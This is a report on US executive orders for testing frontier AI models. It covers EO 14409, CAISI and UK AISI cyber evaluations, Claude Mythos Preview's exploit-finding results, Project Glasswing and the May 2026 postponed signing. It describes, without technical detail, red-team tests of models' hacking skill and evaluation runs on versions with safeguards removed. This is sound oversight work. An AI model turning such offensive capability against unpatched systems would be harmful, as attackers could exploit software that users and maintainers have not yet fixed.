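# US executive orders on testing frontier AI models, and the argument that testing costs competitiveness

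## What is being tested, by whom, and why it became urgent in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs US agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, roughly their skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software and networks. It also tells them to design a voluntary scheme in which AI companies give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other outside organizations get them.

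The models at issue are foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time, so it may be ordinary a year later. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, adds a narrower label, "covered frontier model", for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model with alarming capabilities in biology could still fall outside it.

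Testers measure and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The order's own benchmark is secret, but government testers have described other cyber tests in some detail. For one of them, "The Last Ones", the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The test is a 32-step attack on that network, from first exploring it to taking full control, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The AI model starts with access to the network, works on its own, and is scored by how many steps it completes.

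In July 2026, British and American government testers ran this test on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole path in one of ten attempts, while the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network has no defenders watching it, and its builders deliberately included a way in. A full score therefore shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network, but not how it would do against a large bank.

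In a pre-release review, the government runs tests of this kind on a model before its developer releases it. The review window is the time the government has to run them. Trusted partners are organizations that get a covered model before its general release, mainly so they can find and fix security flaws before most attackers have a model as good.

### The agencies

Six federal bodies share the work. The order gives none of them the power to license a model or forbid its release.

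| Body | Where it sits | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | Test models under voluntary agreements with developers; assess foreign models; write guidelines |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department | Help build the classified benchmark; its director decides which models count as covered |
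| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Help build the benchmark; issue binding security directives to civilian federal agencies; help local authorities, hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House | Advise on the benchmark and on which models count as covered |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House | Advise on the same questions, through the president's science assistant |
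| Treasury Department | Cabinet department | Share the lead on the benchmark and the voluntary scheme; run a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI helps to find |

CISA's directives are the one compulsory instrument in the table, and they bind government agencies, not AI companies.

Press accounts differ on who builds the benchmark. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) named the White House science office, NIST and CISA, with the NSA then deciding which systems meet the threshold. The order itself has the Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the benchmark in consultation with the science assistant and NIST. It does not mention CAISI, the body with the most experience of testing commercial models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress,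 noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark.

### Federal testing before the order

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST after President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each company signed a memorandum giving the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure capabilities and risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways the companies could make their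 models safer.

These memorandums were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The Congressional Research Service observed that they also provided for no public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, but the institute survived. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) was hostile to regulation in tone ("Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards"), but it kept the core of the institute's old job. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating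 on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to examine foreign AI systems, including for backdoors, which are hidden means of access or control. As part of that work, it later evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields.

Seven weeks later the administration's AI Action Plan followed the same pattern. Most of the plan (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) concerns removing rules, building data centers and exporting American technology. Near the end it recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. Its rationale is that the United States leads in AI capability, so the dangers in American models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. On that view, testing provides early warning and is compatible with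 a policy of racing ahead.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A commercial model refuses many requests for help with hacking, so testing it would measure its refusals as much as its ability. Experts from other agencies could take part in the evaluations. CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to match the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions.

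The 2025 statement referred to unclassified evaluations, but the new agreements supported testing in classified environments, as Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) also reported. Evaluators could now, in principle, test a model on problems that the government would not show to its developer.

The 2024 and 2026 announcements don't mention a deadline for testing, a score that a model must stay under, or a power to delay a release. The 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements". CAISI could report its findings to a company, which could then decide how to respond.

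### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release. The model is general-purpose, but its skill at breaking software got most of the attention. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own technical account, reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

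The jump is clearest in an experiment with the Firefox browser. Anthropic had asked its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to attack. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with its new model, Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning.

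Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to hack. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Every frontier developer was pursuing those improvements, so there was little reason to expect Mythos Preview to stay unusual for long.

Those results come from the developer. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* broadly supports them, though its conclusions are more limited. The institute used "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.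 UK AISI cautioned that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. In a later round of UK AISI testing, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same test in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three.

Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) describes a coalition that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, backed by $100 million in usage credits. After about six weeks, some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated as high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

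Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic was also scanning over 1,000 open-source projects. It estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, of which 75 had been patched by 22 May. The number was low partly because many of the reports were recent, but serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The practical argument for delaying a finished model's general release is that the model finds flaws faster than people can fix them, and anyone who gets it in the meantime can attack flaws that are still unpatched. Anthropic said it was also holding back because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

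### How the administration moved towards testing

The White House had taken the opposite approach for the previous year. In Paris in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Fortune (2026) said David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, best embodied the policy.

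On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest US banks at short notice to make sure they were preparing their defenses. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that regulators consider every bank summoned important to the whole financial system. This early involvement may help explain why the Treasury has such a large part in an order about AI testing. Three days after the announcement, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", which suggests a larger government role in the delay than Anthropic's account does.

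Vance held a call with the heads of the leading technology companies the same month, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person familiar with Bessent's thinking told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Bessent understood Anthropic was a private company, "but there is a role for government to play here." A White House official said any new technology the government might use would need a period of technical evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

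The meeting was awkward because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year in a contract dispute. The decision effectively blacklisted the company, and Anthropic was fighting it in court. By early May, White House staff were working on guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models anyway. The government feared what Mythos Preview could do in the wrong hands, but it also wanted the model for its own defense.

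Mythos Preview seems to have turned testing from a minor item of policy into an urgent one, but it was probably not the whole cause. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which met technology companies and trade groups in late April, was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test the security of models that federal, state and local governments use. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites two people who described that plan, one of whom said that it predated Mythos. The Action Plan had also given CAISI its testing role nine months earlier. Even once testing became urgent, the administration was divided between economic and technology advisers, who feared anything that would complicate the release of new models, and national security officials, who feared a major AI-enabled cyberattack.

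CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, argued that AI developers, rather than the federal government, were driving both the technology and the policy debate. Anthropic had decided by itself which partners would get the most capable hacking tool yet announced. That gave the government an obvious reason to want its own measurements and a say in choosing them, and the order provides for both.

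Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reported that Trump called off a first signing on 21 May over worries about the US lead on China. He signed an order without a ceremony twelve days later. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the result but told the Associated Press that the administration was having to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year" (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). On the day of the signing, Anthropic announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

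### Timeline

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department then sets up the US AI Safety Institute.
- **29 August 2024:** The institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **3 June 2025:** Lutnick announces that the institute will become CAISI.
- **23 July 2025:** The AI Action Plan gives CAISI the lead in testing frontier models for national security risks.
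- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. Bessent and Powell meet the heads of large banks.
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **21 May 2026:** Trump calls off the signing of a first version of the order.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **1 August 2026:** Deadline for the agencies to produce the classified benchmark and the voluntary scheme.

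## How an executive order is drafted and what it can require

Executive Order 14409 is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, which explains most of its strengths and weaknesses as a way to get AI models tested. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines an executive order or sets out how a president must write one. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for Congress, traces the practice to George Washington, who asked the heads of his departments for "a clear account" of their affairs.

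### The drafting route

The formal procedure comes from another executive order, which President John F. Kennedy issued in 1962 and later presidents amended. The text, in the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 11030* (1962), covers everything from who must approve a draft to the width of its margins. Richards added an account of how drafting works in practice, based partly on a scholar's interviews with former officials. Together they give roughly this sequence:

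1. An official in the White House or an agency writes a first text. Sometimes the president has asked for it. In other cases an agency wants a policy that would bind other agencies, which it has no power to do alone. The sponsor can still drop the idea quietly.
2. The draft goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, with a letter explaining its purpose, its effect and its relation to existing law. OMB circulates it to agencies with an interest, and they comment on both policy and law. Arguments over wording commonly take at least three drafts. A text can stall here for a long time, because any affected agency can object and OMB's director has to approve the result.
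3. OMB sends the approved draft to the attorney general, who has delegated the review to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). OLC checks form and legality, including whether the president has the power that the draft relies on. A legal objection can send the drafters back to rewrite it.
4. The Office of the Federal Register checks the format and looks for typing errors. In urgent cases the attorney general can skip this step and send the draft straight to the president.
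5. The White House staff secretary makes sure that the relevant offices around the president support the draft. The president then receives it with OLC's certification and a memo on any remaining disagreements, so an adviser who lost an argument in the earlier rounds can raise it again.
6. The president signs, or doesn't.
7. The Office of the Federal Register publishes the signed order. The Federal Register notes that publication always comes at least a day after signing, and typically several days. The order does not have to wait for publication to take effect, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains.

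Executive Order 14409 assigned work to several departments and White House offices, so many people had a stake in its wording. It appeared in the Federal Register on 5 June, three days after Trump signed it.

Only the president can stop a draft for good. Under Kennedy's order, a draft can still go to the president if OMB's director or the attorney general disapproves, as long as it includes a statement of the reasons for disapproval. Skipping steps also carries no legal penalty. Richards cited a *New York Times* report that Trump signed his first order restricting travel from certain countries, in 2017, "with little or no legal review". White House officials may also take shortcuts when a subject is politically sensitive or they fear leaks.

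Presidents seldom take part in drafting executive orders, so agencies can negotiate a text for months before the president considers it. Trump called off the signing planned for 21 May 2026 at the only stage where one person's doubts are enough to stop an order.

### Where an order gets its legal force

An executive order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president gets from the Constitution or from Congress. A president can more easily tell agencies how to use the powers and money they already have than bind a private company. Orders on domestic matters seldom rest on the president's constitutional powers alone.

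The leading case on the limits of executive orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court struck down the order because no statute or constitutional provision gave Truman that power. Congress had earlier considered and rejected seizure as a way of settling strikes. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

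An order that made every AI developer submit its new models to the government and wait for approval would probably fall into the uncertain middle of Jackson's scheme, because it would have no statute to rely on. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409, federal bills to require testing before release were still only proposals. Jackson expected the outcome of such middle cases to depend more on events than on legal theory. Courts give presidents more room on national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry from certain countries because the immigration statute let the president decide whose entry to suspend, when, and for how long. However, no equivalent statute covers the release of AI models.

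A president who wanted to reserve federal grants or contracts for developers that accept testing would also have to show legal authority to do so. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against a Trump order that threatened to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, because Congress controls spending and had not authorized that condition. In 1996 another appeals court struck down an order that barred federal contracts with employers who hired permanent replacements during a lawful strike.

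A president also cannot spend more than Congress has appropriated, so an executive order can tell an agency to test AI models but cannot give it new funding for the work.

An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can normally revoke it at once, without asking Congress. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. An AI company deciding whether to build staff and secure facilities around a government testing scheme has to allow for the possibility that a later president will revoke the order behind it. Congress can make a policy more durable by writing it into law.

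### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 bound companies because it relied on a statute. Most of the order directed agencies to write guidelines, plans and reports, but Section 4.2 directed the commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act to require information from AI developers.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that American industry could supply the military. It lets the president put defense contracts ahead of other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. The president can use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot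 be met in another way. An order keeping a finished AI model off the market would be hard to justify under those conditions.

Biden's order relied on a lesser-known part of the Act, section 705. It allows the president to demand information and reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to administer the Act. This includes collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it.

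The order applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defined this as a foundation model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

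Such abilities are hard to establish before a model exists, so the working threshold was the amount of computation used in training, which a company can estimate in advance. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

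Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training takes longer, because clusters do not run at their theoretical maximum.

Developers had to tell the government about three things:

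- their training activities and plans, including how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any they had run that covered biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, or whether a model could copy itself.

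Section 4.2 required companies to report their tests but did not require them to run any. Before NIST's guidance existed, a company that had done no red-teaming could apparently comply by reporting that it had done none. The section also did not let the Commerce Department test a model itself or delay its release.

#### The proposed reporting rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a rule to make such reporting regular (Federal Register, 2024). A company would email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and 14 days to correct any incomplete answer. A company with nothing more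 to report would have to confirm that for seven further quarters before it could stop emailing BIS.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, because all or virtually all models then in use had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. It put the total paperwork burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks' work for one person, which is trivial compared with the cost of a training run of that size.

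Companies had more reason to worry about confidentiality. The answers would describe unreleased products and the security around them. BIS called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Act protects it from disclosure unless the president determines that keeping it secret is contrary to the national defense.

The legal argument was that AI had become part of the defense industry. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software were already using AI models, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable ones and whether they were reliable and secure. That seems a reasonable use of a power to study industry. Collecting test results on whether outsiders could use a model to make a biological weapon is more of a stretch, although BIS argued that it needed the results to decide what defenses to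 invest in. A company that disagreed would probably have sued over the Commerce Department's demand rather than the order itself, because courts do not review the president's own actions under the Administrative Procedure Act.

#### Revocation, and what remained

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The reporting rule was still a proposal.

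The revocation removed the president's instruction but left the Defense Production Act in place, and Trump has since used the Act freely for energy projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants, all from $1 billion that Congress had set aside in July 2025. In March and September 2026 Trump signed orders extending powers under the Act to the energy and interior secretaries. He also issued separate findings that natural gas and grid equipment were essential to national defense. An administration willing to stretch the Act this far for pipelines could have tried to use it again to require reports on AI models, so leaving it out of Executive Order 14409 looks like a policy choice.

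The Act is also a weak basis for a permanent scheme, because most of it expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counted at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that do not expire, and the reporting power in section 705 is not one of them. A stopgap measure, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. A reporting duty based on section 705 could therefore end because Congress missed a deadline, even if the president wanted to keep it.

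### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Biden's order and Trump's both begin by invoking the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", but Trump's cites no statute that would compel a developer to do anything. Its section on frontier models also states that it may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Order 14409 |
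|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | Defense Production Act | None |
| What brings a model within its terms | Computing power used in training | Cyber capability, measured against a classified threshold |
| What the developer provides | Compulsory reports on training, security and test results | Voluntary access to the model itself |
| Who runs the tests | The developer | The government |

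Trump's order requires less of companies, but it seeks access to their models rather than reports of tests they ran using their own methods. With access, government testers can find things that a company missed or did not look for. The Congressional Research Service warned, however, of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

The order ends with a page of general provisions similar to those in most executive orders. Three of the clauses matter for a testing program.

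One provision preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including compulsory powers such as export controls. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing has to consider what else the government could do after seeing the results.

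Another provision makes everything in the order "subject to the availability of appropriations". Agencies must pay testers, buy computing time and run classified facilities out of budgets that Congress approved for other plans. The only cost the order assigns to a named department is the cost of publishing it, which the Defense Department pays. The Treasury leads the new clearinghouse for software flaws but had not specifically asked for money for it in the 2027 budget.

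The stopgap law tightened this further. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that it holds most programs at their 2026 funding levels until 11 December 2026 or until Congress passes a full-year budget, whichever comes first. The law also stops agencies from using the money to start any project that had no funding available in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026). A stricter version applies to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Because Trump signed the order in June, agencies had nearly four months to begin work with 2026 money. They can generally continue what that money covered, but an entirely new testing facility would probably have to wait.

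Under the last of the three clauses, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Holding the agencies to the 1 August deadline for the benchmark was therefore up to the president. A rural hospital cannot use the order to demand the defensive tools it mentions, and a researcher cannot use it to demand test results.

Developers cannot sue to enforce the order either. It calls for protection of their confidential information and intellectual property, but a company whose secrets leaked during testing would have to base its claim on some other law or on its agreement with the government. If testers took 45 days instead of the 30 allowed, the developer could not sue over the delay, but nothing in the order would forbid it from releasing the model.

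## Why the May 2026 signing was called off, and what changed

Trump's main public reason for not signing the order on 21 May was that it might get in the way of the US lead over China. Most of the rest comes from officials and industry figures who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some of them had taken sides in the argument. The on-record evidence is mainly television remarks, posts on X, and denials from Elon Musk and Meta. Readers can also compare the leaked draft with the order Trump signed twelve days later.

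### The comparison with drug approval

On 6 May, the day after CAISI announced its new testing agreements, Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order on future AI models. He said companies would release them "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States, so the comparison implied that AI models would need a license. Hassett also thought it "really quite likely" that the testing would extend to all AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House did not say whether the testing would be compulsory.

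Susie Wiles responded the same day from a new account on X. She wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. Its one goal was to "ensure the best and safest tech is deployed rapidly". The order's opening section uses almost the same phrase, with "most secure technology" in place of "safest tech". Either Wiles was quoting an existing draft or the drafters borrowed from her. Hassett soon retreated, telling CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

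Hassett's remark may have been closer to internal discussions than the reaction suggested. In *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, published by the conservative news site the Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that officials had considered a draft requiring early access to new models. Some wanted companies to submit their models before they could win government contracts. By 20 May, the same sources said, only voluntary vetting remained, and the draft did not say what would happen if testers found a model dangerous. The leaked text confirms both claims about the draft.

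David Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in late March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. On his podcast in May, he called the concerns about Claude Mythos Preview legitimate, but said government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already holding such models back. In *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Pigman (2026) also quoted Sacks's warning that "AI ideologues or doomers" wanted a permanent new apparatus in Washington. On Fox Business, Sacks said that Chinese models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months, so the urgent task was to strengthen American systems.

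### The contest over who would test

The Commerce Department already had a testing body, CAISI, but national security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to have a larger role. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in the Washington Post, described the dispute based on unnamed sources, one of whom called it a "knife fight". The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had proposed putting a new center for evaluating AI models in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies.

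On Friday 8 May, the web page announcing CAISI's new agreements disappeared. The reason has not been confirmed. *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why. The White House and the Commerce Department would not comment on the record.

Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thought the intelligence agencies should take part in testing but not be in charge of it. They know a great deal about hacking, but a model might also help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's specialty. Still, the argument for moving the work away from CAISI had some force, because its staff did not necessarily have access to the classified information or advanced hacking expertise found elsewhere in government (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI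 executive order*).

The Treasury entered the contest through Scott Bessent, who had led much of the response to Mythos Preview. But Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* noted that the national cyber director's office, which has a few dozen staff, reportedly did much of the drafting.

The leaked draft shows that by 21 May the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had the lead roles, as they later did in the signed order. The draft included neither Cairncross's proposed intelligence center nor CAISI, and it gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

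### Fourteen days or 90

The other dispute was about time. On 19 May, the national cyber director's office briefed AI companies on a plan to let agencies see advanced models up to 90 days before release, according to *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (Srivastava, 2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. The article is a Reuters summary of an anonymously sourced report in The Information.

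Three unnamed people told Politico that industry officials wanted 14 days, and *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) gives a similar account from two unnamed sources. One of Politico's sources said industry officials also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews, which suggests that the companies were not simply trying to keep testing with the friendlier Commerce Department.

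The length of the review window matters because reviews can overlap. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months, or about one every 15 days. At that pace, if every model had used the full window, a 90-day limit would have put about six models under review at once, a 30-day limit two, and a 14-day limit about one. Probably few releases would meet the classified threshold, so the real load should be lighter. But the agencies would still have needed far more staff and computing power for a 90-day window than for a 14-day one.

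Not all the companies opposed the order. In mid-May, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had called for some version of CAISI's testing to become "sort of a required thing at a national level" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026). Kahn wrote that Anthropic had also indicated support for the voluntary scheme.

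### 20 and 21 May

Reporters do not agree on every time, but their accounts give roughly this sequence:

- **Wednesday 20 May:** The White House invites the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony in the Oval Office the next afternoon, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*.
- **Wednesday night:** Officials are still arguing about how heavily the order would weigh on industry, an unnamed federal official told the Washington Post, whose account also appeared as *Silicon override* (2026). Sacks begins to object that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. This comes from an unnamed senior White House official quoted by Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*.
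- **Thursday morning:** Sacks calls Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", according to the same official. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.
- **Later on Thursday morning:** Trump, at an Oval Office event about refrigerants, tells reporters that he has postponed the signing. This is on the record. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on their way to Washington, the White House calls it off. Its email to guests promises details of "a future date".
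- **Thursday afternoon:** Trump speaks by phone to executives including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and then tells his staff that the order cannot go forward. This is from one unnamed person in the Washington Post account.

Accounts differ on whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before or after he decided not to sign. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, citing unnamed sources, reports that both men spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied this on X, writing that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the decision.

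Both denials are self-interested, but they fit the Washington Post's more detailed chronology. The Post also credited the two men with helping to persuade Trump. Calls on Thursday afternoon could have hardened his position or delayed the order's return, but they could not have caused the cancellation that morning. The evidence that Sacks intervened in time is much better, though it still comes from anonymous sources.

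Officials had reason to feel misled. Cairncross, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios and the staff secretary Will Scharf had all helped brief Sacks that week. Sacks told them he could accept the order but wanted a shorter window, according to an unnamed person cited in *Silicon override*.

According to unnamed officials, Sacks warned Trump that reviews would slow innovation, could make the US lose the race with China, and could hold up small updates to existing models. The officials said the drafters replied that "up to 90 days" was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait. Sacks had a point about updates, because the draft did not distinguish a new model from a new version of an old one. If a model had already passed the threshold, a slightly better version would presumably pass it too. He also reportedly warned that a future administration could abuse the system. The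 drafters replied that the order would not bind a future administration. That is legally correct, but it does not address the worry that a future president would inherit a working review system and find it easier to make compulsory.

Trump said publicly that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", but did not name them. He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes more of his remarks, in which he also credited AI with "tremendous numbers of jobs" and said the order "could have been a blocker". The next day he told Politico that he had been hearing concerns, "but I was also seeing the concerns myself".

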